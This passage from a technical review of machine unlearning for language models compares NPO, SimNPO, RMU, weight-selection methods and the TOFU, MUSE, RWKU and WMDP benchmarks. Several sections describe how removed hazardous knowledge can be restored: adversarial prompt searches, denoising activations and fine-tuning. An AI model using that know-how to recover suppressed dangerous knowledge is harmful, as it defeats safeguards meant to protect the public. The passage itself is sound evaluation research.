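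SimNPO drops the original model from the formula but doesn't use the retrained model either. It pushes hardest on whatever the current model predicts well. The retrained model would also predict the Paris page well, so SimNPO would needlessly damage the current model's predictions on that page.

### Weighting individual tokens

NPO and SimNPO apply a single weight to a whole answer. Wang and colleagues multiply each token's part of the ascent gradient by the token's probability raised to a power. With a power of 5, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.59, one at 0.5 gets 0.03, and one at 0.1 gets 0.00001. The method therefore almost stops lowering a token's probability soon after the model is no longer likely to choose it. They also applied NPO's formula to each token separately, and this version forgot more than ordinary NPO and did less harm to performance on retained text.

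*Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for weighting tokens differently. Giving less weight to tokens the model has already forgotten did more to protect utility. Giving more weight to tokens that carry key information made the forgetting more complete, but identifying them reliably takes tedious manual labelling. The two approaches can conflict because key tokens often have a low probability already, so the first approach would reduce their weight while the second would increase it.

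### Training on replacement answers

A developer can also train the model to give a different answer instead of using gradient ascent. The loss is then ordinary and has a natural stopping point, since training is done once the model reliably gives the new answer. This avoids collapse, but choosing the new answer becomes the hard part.

Eldan and Russinovich made the most careful attempt to choose what the model should learn to predict instead. They estimated in two ways what a model that had never read the Harry Potter books would predict at each point in their text. First, they asked GPT-4 to list names and expressions peculiar to the books and suggest ordinary substitutes, such as "Jon" for "Harry" and "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They put about 1,500 substitutes into the text, ran the original Llama 2 model on it, and recorded the model's predictions.

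Second, they trained a copy of the model further on the books. Any token whose score rose in this copy was probably tied to the story, so they lowered its score in the predictions by five times the rise. They then fine-tuned the original model on the unaltered text, using the resulting predictions as targets. After "Harry Potter studies", for instance, the most likely next word gradually changed from "magic" to "the".

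In the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", simply replacing the target name would teach the model to continue with "Jon", which contradicts the start of the sentence. Eldan and Russinovich reduced such errors by leaving later appearances of a substituted name out of the loss and lowering the probability of the substitute.

A score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007 over 120 steps. Accuracy on common tests fell slightly, for example from 57.7% to 55.7% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. Eldan and Russinovich also found some leaks, such as the model still naming Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports that the published model described *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* as a mystery novel by Chris Moriarty and, in another answer, denied that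 there was a book series called "Harry Potter".

A model retrained without the novels would be unlikely to generate text denying that they exist, because its training data would still include reviews, news and encyclopedia articles about them. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that their method may remove such related knowledge and suggest training the model on it again afterwards. The targets also come from a model trained on the books, with the most recognisable names changed. Eldan and Russinovich suspect that the density of unusual names made unlearning easier, and they are unsure how well the method would work on non-fiction, which often contains ideas that have no special vocabulary.

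A target that takes less work to produce is "I don't know". The developer can fine-tune on this reply directly or use DPO with the refusal as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one. Either way, the target differs from the behavior of the retrained reference model, which would usually guess when asked about an author absent from its training data. Fan and colleagues' version of this method had a forget quality of about two in a billion on TOFU. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also answered commonsense questions by saying they didn't know.

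Training on replacement answers can leave the old answer almost untouched. Wang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to forget 10% of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, then measured how much of a true answer the model could complete when given the beginning. The score was 0.83 before this training and 0.84 after. The reason may be that the training mainly changes how an answer begins, so someone who supplies "She lives at 12" has already got past the point where the model would refuse.

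Alternate preference optimisation (AltPO) uses false but plausible answers generated by the model itself. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes AltPO's loss as a form of DPO that prefers the invented answer to the true one. These answers look more like the retrained reference's guesses than a refusal does. But the reference would spread its guesses over many streets, while the AltPO model has learned to favour particular ones. In the woman's case, it might confidently give an address where somebody else lives.

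### Comparing the methods under the same conditions

Results from separate papers are hard to compare, partly because one name can cover several methods. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as having no explicit retain objective, although Fan and colleagues' SimNPO includes a retain loss. Dorna and colleagues point out that researchers had also used different formulations of NPO on TOFU and MUSE. Dorna's team built a shared software framework and ran eight methods on the same task, removing 10% of TOFU's authors from a one-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model.

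The comparison also includes RMU, which is activation-based, and UNDIAL. UNDIAL lowers the score of each token in the forgotten answer by a fixed amount and trains the model to match its own adjusted predictions, so it has a definite target from the start.

They scored each model from 0 to 1 on forgetting, privacy and utility. A high forgetting score means the model shows little knowledge of the authors. A high privacy score means membership inference tests give about the same results on the model as on the retrained reference. They combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low.

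| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| "I don't know", direct | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
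| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| "I don't know", DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

When privacy is excluded from the three scores, SimNPO falls from first place to sixth and gradient difference rises from last to first. Gradient difference had suppressed almost every sign of the authors, far beyond the retrained reference's score of 0.31, and the privacy tests detect this unusual degree of suppression.

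Ranking by the last column, the harmonic mean of the forgetting and utility scores, would put six of the eight methods above the retrained reference, which scores 0.47. That ranking is a poor fit for the woman's request, because the aim there is to match the reference. It is more useful to a developer who wants to remove a hazardous topic and doesn't mind leaving an obvious gap in the model's knowledge, but even then the scores measure only what those tests draw out of the model.

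Wang and colleagues' comparison shows a similar conflict. They removed TOFU authors from Llama 2, adding a KL penalty to every method, and measured how much of an answer the model could complete when given the rest. The table shows their results for removing 10% of the authors.

| Method | Retained answers (higher is better) | Forgotten answers (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.83 |
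| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Replacement answers | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| NPO | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Ascent weighted by token probability | 0.66 | 0.03 |

Weighted ascent kept the most retained answers and forgot almost as much as plain ascent and RMU. But when Wang and colleagues removed 5% of the authors, NPO had better forget quality, meaning it was closer to the retrained reference. The token-by-token version of NPO almost eliminated the model's ability to complete forgotten answers, yet its forget quality was no better than before unlearning. Wang and colleagues prefer their own methods for practical use because these do less damage to retained text, but acknowledge that the disagreement between the measures needs more study.

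The model trained with NPO lost most of its ability to complete retained answers in this test, but the one in Dorna and colleagues' test kept 99% of its utility. The two groups used different models, retain losses and measures of utility, so the figures don't contradict each other. But they do show that a developer can't predict much about a method's results from its name alone.

### How the settings decide the result

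The retain weight λ can determine whether a method works at all. Zhang and colleagues varied it from 0 to 5 for NPO on the 10% task. Utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose until the weight reached 2 and then fell. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the ordinary form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts, so the model produces well-formed wrong answers like those of the retrained reference. Too much weight on the retain loss makes the push to forget too weak.

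The best retain weight also depends on the size of the request. With its usual settings, NPO reached a forget quality of only about 0.001 when Zhang and colleagues removed half of the authors. Raising the retain weight to 5 brought forget quality above 0.05, with utility above 0.55. To remove 90%, they used a weight of 12. Someone who tested only the usual weight would have concluded that NPO fails on large requests.

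The learning rate sets the size of each step. AdamW, the optimiser used in all these TOFU comparisons, makes updates that are largely unaffected by the overall scale of the loss, so multiplying both terms by ten has little effect. The result depends on the ratio between the terms, the learning rate and the number of steps. Wang and colleagues gave every method the same learning rate on a given model and five passes through the data, about 60 steps for the 5% task. A method that forgets slowly could look weak after so few steps, while a fast one could have time to collapse. In Zhang and colleagues' small classification experiments, ascent was so sensitive to the learning rate that they had to choose one that kept it stable for the full run.

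Researchers can also stop training when forget quality is highest, but developers cannot, because finding that point requires a model retrained without the forget set. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison shows each method at that point. The choice of stopping point matters less for NPO than for gradient ascent, because NPO's forget quality levelled off and stayed there.

Dorna and colleagues tried to tune the methods as a real developer would have to. They allowed up to 27 trials per method, varying the learning rate and settings such as λ and b, and chose the best trial using only the forgetting and utility scores, since the privacy score needs a retrained model. This favours trials that forget more than the reference does, which the final ranking then penalises. NPO's privacy score of 0.06 may therefore reflect the selected settings as much as NPO itself. Some of its other trials may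 have been much closer to the reference, but a developer without a retrained model could not have identified them.

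## Changing internal activations or selected weights

Gradient-based methods specify what a model should output, and training finds weights that produce it. Developers can also set a target for the model's intermediate calculations, or let training change only certain weights. They hope to disrupt the knowledge itself, so that rewording a question no longer retrieves it.

### What an activation is

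A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for the token, called its activations, and produces a new list for the next layer. The model turns the last layer's activations into scores for the next token. A typical model with 7 billion weights has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. The activations depend on the text, while the weights are the same for every prompt.

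Activations in earlier layers carry information about the subject of a text. Researchers read this information by training a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. A probe can often identify which sport an athlete plays from the activations for the athlete's name, before the model has produced an answer.

Making a model less likely to produce particular sentences can leave it able to state the same fact in other words. But if differently worded questions about making a virus more dangerous produce similar activations, changing those activations could spoil the answers to all of them.

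### How RMU works

The best-known method of this kind is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove knowledge that could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They wanted it to remove a whole field of knowledge after training on only a sample of texts about it.

The developer first chooses a layer. Li and colleagues searched from the third layer to the last and chose layer 7 for the open models Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and layer 15 for a third open model, Yi-34B. The developer then draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each activation and scales the resulting vector to a length of 1. This vector, u, is a direction that stays fixed throughout training. The target for hazardous text is u multiplied by a strength c.

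Let h(t) be the chosen layer's activations for token t in the model being changed, and h₀(t) the activations in the original model. The two losses are

forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of the hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens of ordinary text

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so each loss is a squared distance. As in the gradient-based methods, training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss.

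Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values (3, 1) for a hazardous token and a target of (6, 8). The forget loss for that token would be 3² + 7² = 58. If an ordinary token's activations drifted from (3, 1) to (3.1, 1), the retain loss would be only 0.01. Multiplied by α, which is 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, that small drift would add 12 to the total loss, so training strongly discourages changes to the activations for ordinary text.

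RMU changes only the MLP (multilayer perceptron) weights in the chosen layer and the two before it. MLPs process one token at a time and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Training takes at most 500 steps and needs less memory than training the whole model because the loss doesn't depend on the later layers.

Li and colleagues used biology papers and passages about hacking from GitHub as the hazardous text, and Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. They had also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better when the ordinary text was very different from the hazardous text, since similar material could teach the model what it was supposed to forget.

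An earlier version of the method used a target direction meant to make the model's activations on hazardous text resemble those of a novice. Further tests showed that the direction contributed little and that the method worked by making the activations larger, so Li and colleagues switched to a random direction. They attribute the effect to later layers being unable to process activations of that size.

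### What RMU achieved

Li and colleagues tested the models on their own multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. MT-Bench rates conversation from 1 to 10.

| Model and method | Hazardous cybersecurity | Hazardous biology | MMLU | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
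| Zephyr-7B, original | 44.0% | 63.7% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| LLMU | 39.5% | 59.5% | 44.7% | 1.00 |
| SCRUB | 39.3% | 43.8% | 51.2% | 1.43 |
| SSD | 35.0% | 50.2% | 40.7% | 5.48 |
| RMU | 28.2% | 31.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 49.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% | 7.65 |
| RMU | 29.0% | 30.7% | 70.6% | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 52.0% | 74.8% | 68.2% | 8.30 |
| RMU | 30.8% | 34.0% | 67.1% | 8.17 |

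LLMU is a form of gradient ascent. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set while keeping them close on the retain set. RMU beat both by a wide margin, though Li and colleagues had to adapt SCRUB and SSD from research on image classifiers.

Overall MMLU accuracy fell only slightly, but it fell much more in subjects close to the unlearned topics. Zephyr's accuracy dropped from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology and from 65% to 45% in computer security. In college biology it fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%, and in college computer science from 50% to 49%. RMU therefore left most biology knowledge intact but removed introductory virology, which a nursing student might reasonably ask about.

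These figures show that the models answer questions on the topic much worse than before, but not whether they resemble models that never learned it, because Li and colleagues had no retrained model for comparison. A model trained without the hazardous papers might score well above 25%, since general knowledge of biology is enough to rule out some wrong answers. RMU substitutes random numbers instead of trying to estimate such a model's activations.

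The difference shows in the text an unlearned model writes. When Li and colleagues tried to force the unlearned Yi model to explain how to make influenza more virulent, its reply consisted mostly of the words "A" and "More". A model never trained on the subject would presumably write something fluent and vague. If a developer used RMU on texts about the woman from earlier examples, the model might produce similar nonsense whenever her name came up, which would reveal that information about her had been removed.

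Li and colleagues checked whether the unlearned models still held the hazardous knowledge internally. Probes trained on the models' activations answered the hazardous questions only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also used an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model answer when added to a prompt. The attack succeeded on the original Yi model in under 50 steps and failed on the unlearned one after 2,500, though they tried only one prompt per subject.

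*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains why that attack fails. The attack uses gradients to choose which words to change, but RMU gives hazardous text almost the same activations whatever the words are, so the gradient is close to zero and cannot guide the search. This protects against this kind of attack, but it is weak evidence that the knowledge has gone. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports that removing the noise from the activations restores most of the model's coherence and a significant part of its hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could restore the lost performance, and recommend RMU for companies that keep their weights private.

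### Why the layer and the strength matter

Dang and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at every layer from the third to the last, with the strength c fixed at 6.5. It worked in layers 3 to 10 and had little effect from layer 11 onwards.

The reason is that activations grow through the network. In the early layers, activations on hazardous text had a length below 6.5. Training lengthened them towards the target, and the forget loss fell. In later layers they were already longer than 6.5, and training did not change their length, so the forget loss never settled.

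A larger c lowers accuracy on the hazardous questions faster but also damages MMLU scores more. The right value varies greatly between models. Li and colleagues used 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for Mixtral, both at layer 7.

Dang and colleagues' solution, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length for each hazardous text to a fixed multiple of the length of that text's activations in the original model. With a multiple of 5, it worked at most layers. At layer 7, it reduced Zephyr's accuracy to 23.7% on hazardous biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, compared with 28.8% on both for ordinary RMU in the same experiments. MMLU accuracy was also lower, at 55.0% compared with 56.8% for ordinary RMU. The developer still has to find the multiple by trial and error, but no longer has to search for a different strength at each layer.

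Both versions push every activation towards the target, regardless of what the activation encodes. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises this because hazardous and harmless knowledge share much of the same activation space, and proposes changing only selected features. *Nullify* (2026) steers activations without training. This may be convenient, but changing activations only while the model runs is a form of suppression.

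### Scoring the weights

Another group of methods changes only the weights that appear to matter most for the forget set. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup published in 2024, does this without further training. It scores each weight by its average squared gradient, an approximation to the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. SSD calculates one score on the forget set and another on the data the model should keep, and shrinks the weight if the first score is more than a chosen multiple of the second.

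Suppose a weight scores 0.02 on the forget set and 0.001 on the other data, a ratio of 20. With a threshold of 5 and the simplest shrinkage setting, SSD multiplies that weight by 1/20 and leaves a weight with a ratio of 2 unchanged. SSD is quick to compute, but it did badly in Li and colleagues' test on Zephyr, where accuracy fell by 13.5 points on hazardous biology but by 17.4 points on MMLU. Many of the weights it shrank must also have been useful for other subjects.

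SalUn, an earlier method from the group behind SimNPO, calculates the gradient of the forget loss and marks the weights where it is largest. The developer then freezes the other weights and fine-tunes the marked ones, for example on the forget images with random wrong labels. SalUn came close to the retrained reference on small image classifiers. But it ranks weights without using the retain set, so a weight that matters for everything can rank as highly as one that matters only for the forget set. *SIMU* (2025), which reviews methods of this type, notes that most had been tested on models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, and that their use on models that generate text was largely unexplored.

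WAGLE, which Jia and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, uses both sets. For a weight θ, let f be the gradient of the forget loss and r the gradient of the retain loss. The score is

θ × f − (1/γ) × r × f

The first term estimates how much the forget loss would drop if the weight were zero. The second adjusts for the weight's effect on what the model should keep, where γ is the average curvature of the retain loss. The developer then runs an ordinary unlearning method such as NPO on the weights with the highest scores. In the original procedure these are the top 80%, so the main effect of the scoring is to protect the other 20%. Jia and colleagues reported that WAGLE improved several unlearning methods.

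### Looking for the place where a fact is stored

The scores in these methods come from gradients and don't explain what a weight does. Interpretability research, which studies how networks compute their answers, offers a more specific account. An MLP's output can be written as

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Each v is a value vector, a fixed list of weights, and each m is a coefficient that depends on the text. In this view, value vectors store facts or concepts, and the coefficients determine which of them the model uses. A prompt about the capital of France would produce large coefficients for vectors connected with Paris.

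*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified hundreds of vectors that encode recognisable concepts in two language models. Existing unlearning methods mostly stopped the models from using these vectors but barely changed the vectors themselves. Directly damaging the vectors removed the knowledge they encoded and made the models less vulnerable to attacks.

A value vector often mixes several concepts, so deleting the whole vector can harm concepts other than the target. PISCES, a 2025 method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, separates the mixture with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. PISCES looks for features related to the target concept and subtracts only those from the value vectors. In the reported results, it erased modestly more than earlier methods and had a larger advantage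 in preserving related knowledge.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) looked for whole layers to change. They distinguish the layers that look up a fact from later parts of the network that extract it and format it as an answer. They argue that common methods of locating knowledge, which measure which components most affect the output, tend to pick out the extraction parts, and that damaging those parts leaves the fact available to anyone who finds another way to ask.

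They found the lookup layers by using probes on a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play one of three sports. They chose the layers where a probe's accuracy rose sharply, because the model seemed to add the sport to its representation of the athlete there. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers, teaching three models of 7 to 9 billion weights the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they trained components chosen by causal tracing, one of the output-based methods, and, separately, the whole model.

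Guo and colleagues trained the models on questions in one format, then tested them with multiple choice. Models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the others. When the researchers retrained these models on half of the true facts, about 20% of the other half came back, compared with up to 63% in models where causal tracing had determined which parts to edit. In models edited with output-based methods, probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers.

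The advantage was smaller when the task was to change every athlete in one sport, where most ways of choosing the weights did about equally well. The researchers also had to analyse the models by hand, with a separate procedure for facts that don't fall into a few categories. Teaching a model that a basketball player plays golf is also an edit, which replaces one answer with another, whereas the woman whose address is in the training data wants the model to give no answer.

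### Does the location matter?

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption behind all these methods. It first compared three methods of selecting value vectors with random selection. In each case, NPO was run on 10% of the value vectors in two language models to remove 10% of TOFU's invented authors. Activations picks vectors with large coefficients on the forget set. MemFlex picks vectors whose gradients are large on the forget set and point in a different direction on the retain set. The third method was WAGLE, adapted to score whole vectors.

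Unlearning usually involves a trade-off between forgetting and retention, and comparing methods at an arbitrary point can favour one side. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the original and unlearned weights in different proportions and measured the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. They also recorded forget quality at the point where utility had fallen to 95% of its original level. Forget quality is on a logarithmic scale, where values nearer zero are better.

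| Vectors chosen by | Llama 3.1 8B, trade-off | Llama 3.1 8B, forget quality | OLMo 2 7B, trade-off | OLMo 2 7B, forget quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random choice scored best in every column. Lee and colleagues also ran WAGLE as its inventors had, on the top 80% of individual weights in the Llama model. A random 80% did slightly better on the trade-off (0.536 versus 0.532) and clearly better on forget quality (−11.40 versus −13.54).

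To rule out the possibility that these methods simply pick the wrong vectors, Lee and colleagues created models in which they knew where the knowledge was. They fine-tuned each model on the retain set to get a retrained reference. They then picked a random 10% of the value vectors and trained the model on the forget set while allowing only those vectors to change, so everything it learned about the authors to be forgotten had to be stored in them. They ran four unlearning methods on those vectors and, separately, on a different random 10%. The table gives the average trade-off scores over five runs.

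| Method | Llama, correct vectors | Llama, other vectors | OLMo, correct vectors | OLMo, other vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascent weighted by token probability | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the right place made almost no difference. Average scores differed by at most 0.007, and no difference in trade-off or forget quality was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues then trained the Llama model to match the reference model's MLP outputs at every layer, a much more direct target than any developer has. Training the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as training the right ones.

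This is possible because different changes to the weights can produce the same score. Suppose the vectors that store the woman's address add 3 to the score for "Elm". Unlearning can remove that 3, or it can change other vectors so that they subtract 3. The final score is the same, but after the second change the address is still in the weights. Lee and colleagues' measures depend on what the model or its layers produce, so they can't distinguish removal from cancellation. Their experiment is good evidence that a developer doesn't need the right location to change the answers, but it doesn't show whether the location affects how easily the old answers come back.

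Even with the correct vectors, forget quality at 95% utility was −8.56 at best, far below the 0.05 that Zhang and colleagues count as meaningful forgetting, so all the methods the study compares failed that test. The RMU runs used layer 21 with a strength of 2, which may be a weak combination given what Dang and colleagues found in a similar-sized model. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that confining knowledge to chosen vectors is artificial, and that normally trained models may behave differently.

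In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used a similar design but also tested whether the information came back. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Text about each group could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the weights eligible for this kind of training. Ordinary text, mixed in with the personal details, could change all the weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three supplied the retain set.

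They then checked how well each unlearning method's changes matched the weights that held the forgotten details. A score of 1 means the changes pick out exactly those weights, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method was SimNPO, at 0.515. It suppressed the addresses well, but its changes hardly favoured the weights that stored them. When Boglioni and colleagues confined plain gradient difference to the correct weights, it scored 0.915. This version forgot at least as well as SimNPO, did less damage to the model's general abilities, and leaked the fewest email addresses after further training on other people's details. For phone numbers and driving licences, however, SimNPO resisted leaking after such training equally well.

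This result supports Guo and colleagues' view that the location affects how lasting the removal is, and it is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding about outputs, but it is a less clean test. The version with the correct location differed from SimNPO in both loss and location, and the main comparison did not include gradient difference confined to an equally large set of wrong weights. Without that control, it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from choosing the right weights.

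A developer with an ordinary model has no record of where in it the woman's address is stored. Earlier research that Boglioni and colleagues cite found that attribution methods pick out largely the same neurons for different memorised passages, so damaging those neurons could affect many unrelated passages. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be very localised, and suggest that developers who train on sensitive data confine it to known weights from the start, much as FlexOlmo does with a separate expert for each data owner.

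## How forgetting is measured, and what the scores miss

The most direct way to check unlearning is to compare the model with the retrained reference. Asking the model about the forgotten material and counting its mistakes takes less compute. The two methods can give different results, because a model can also fail the questions when its knowledge is only suppressed or when it has been damaged more generally. The four best-known benchmarks for language models, TOFU, MUSE, RWKU and WMDP, rely on a reference to different degrees, so they can test different aims.

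### TOFU's invented authors

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests forgetting with invented people, so that researchers know exactly where a model learned about them. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. In early trials it gave most authors birth years in the 1970s and books with titles about "echoes" and "whispers", so the team fixed details such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs in advance. They then fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 answers. The task is to make this model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The result is compared with the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, which takes little computing to produce.

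Forget quality, the benchmark's main score, starts from a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author:

truth ratio = average probability of five false answers ÷ probability of the true answer, reworded

The probabilities are averages per token, so long answers are not at a disadvantage. The true answer is reworded because training may have raised the probability of the exact original wording. If a model gives the false answers a probability of 0.1 and the reworded true answer 0.4, the ratio is 0.25. A model that was never trained on text about the author might give 0.2 to both, for a ratio of 1.

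A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's. For any value r, each model has some share of questions with a ratio below r, and the test finds the r at which these shares differ most. It then gives the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This probability, the p-value, is the forget quality. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the models, and a value below 0.05 means it detects one.

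A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. A largest gap of 0.10 gives a forget quality of about 0.99 with 2 authors (40 questions), but about 0.04, which fails, with 20 authors (400 questions). A high score on the smallest task is therefore weak evidence of a close match. The test also compares the two sets of ratios as a whole, without checking that each question has a similar ratio in both models.

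TOFU scores utility separately. It applies three measures to each of three sets of questions, about the retained authors, real authors and general facts, and takes the harmonic mean of the nine results. Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods, including gradient ascent and training on "I don't know". On Llama 2, none reached a forget quality above 0.01 when removing 2 authors. With more authors to remove, some models scored well on forgetting but were by then unusable. For example, one answered a question about an author's plans with a phrase that ended in "running running running".

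TOFU tests whether a method removes the influence of listed examples. Those examples are the only source of the facts they contain, so removing their influence should also remove the knowledge. This makes the experiment clean, but TOFU doesn't test the removal of widespread facts, such as the capital of France.

### MUSE's six criteria

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used real text from BBC news articles published after the model's pretraining and from the Harry Potter books. Three of its criteria reflect what the text's owner would want, which is for the model not to copy the text, answer questions about it, or show any sign of having trained on it. The others reflect what a developer would want, which is to keep the model useful, remove large amounts of text, and handle successive removal requests.

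To measure copying, they give the model the start of a passage and score how far its continuation overlaps with the real one, using ROUGE-L, which counts words that appear in the same order. They score answers to questions the same way. For the third criterion they use membership inference. They take passages from the forget set and similar passages the model has never seen, and calculate the chance that a random forget passage looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. If this chance is A for the unlearned model and B for the retrained reference, the score is

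membership score = 100 × (A − B) ÷ B

For the news articles, B was 0.47, close to chance. The original model recognised almost every forget passage, so A was near 0 and the score near −100. A score of 108 means A was about 0.98, so the forgotten articles were less familiar to the model than articles it had never seen. Either extreme reveals which articles were in the training data. The table shows some of the news results.

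| Model | Copying | Answers on forgotten text | Membership score | Answers on retained text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |

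Gradient ascent has the best score on three of the four measures because it destroyed the model. MUSE scores a model as better the less it copies the forgotten text and the less it correctly answers questions about it, although the reference model, retrained without that text, scores well above zero on both. Only the membership score compares each model directly with the reference.

Lee and colleagues also enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens and, separately, made four successive unlearning requests of 0.8 million tokens each. Utility fell as the forget set grew and as the requests accumulated. They concluded that the methods were not ready for practical use.

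### RWKU and WMDP

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on 200 famous people whom most language models have already learned about. A developer receives only a name, such as Stephen King, with no list of documents to remove and no retain set. Jin and colleagues suggest having the model write texts about the person, then unlearning those texts. Over half of the benchmark's 13,131 questions about these people use tricks to draw out an answer, such as role play or asking the question in reverse. The model should still be able to answer another 11,379 questions on closely related subjects.

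The unlearned models revealed more on the trick questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences than on plain questions. Removing several people at once was much harder than removing one and could make a model collapse. RWKU has no retrained reference model, and making one would require finding every document that mentions Stephen King. The benchmark can show that a model retains some knowledge, but if the model fails every question, the knowledge may be gone or only well suppressed.

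WMDP, for which Li and colleagues developed RMU, also has no reference. Its first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry and cost over $200,000 to produce. To avoid publishing a manual for attackers, the question writers covered knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks what an attacker needs. They add that a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the pieces.

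| Benchmark | What the model should lose | Retrained reference | What the scores can test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | yes | removal of influence, which here also means the knowledge |
| MUSE | news articles or novels | yes | removal of influence (membership score); suppression (copying and answers) |
| RWKU | facts about famous people | no | how well suppression holds up under varied questions |
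| WMDP | hazardous knowledge | no | whether the model answers hazard questions worse |

### How refusing everything earns a perfect score

Suppose a company removes a set of articles from a model and then asks 100 questions about them. A reference model retrained without the articles answers 30 correctly, because other articles cover the same events. It guesses wrongly on 60 and declines 10. The table below uses invented numbers to compare three other models with this reference. The suppression score is the share of questions a model does not answer correctly. The distance is the smallest number of replies that would have to change columns to match the reference's totals.

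| Model | Correct | Wrong guess | Refusal | Suppression score | Distance from reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90 | 8 | 2 | 10% | 60 |
| Retrained reference | 30 | 60 | 10 | 70% | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 90 |
| Close approximation | 33 | 56 | 11 | 67% | 4 |

The model that refuses everything has a perfect suppression score, yet it is farther from the reference than the original model, which has forgotten nothing. The close approximation has the lowest suppression score of any model apart from the original, so a researcher who ranked methods by suppression alone would put the best one last.

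### The 2023 competition

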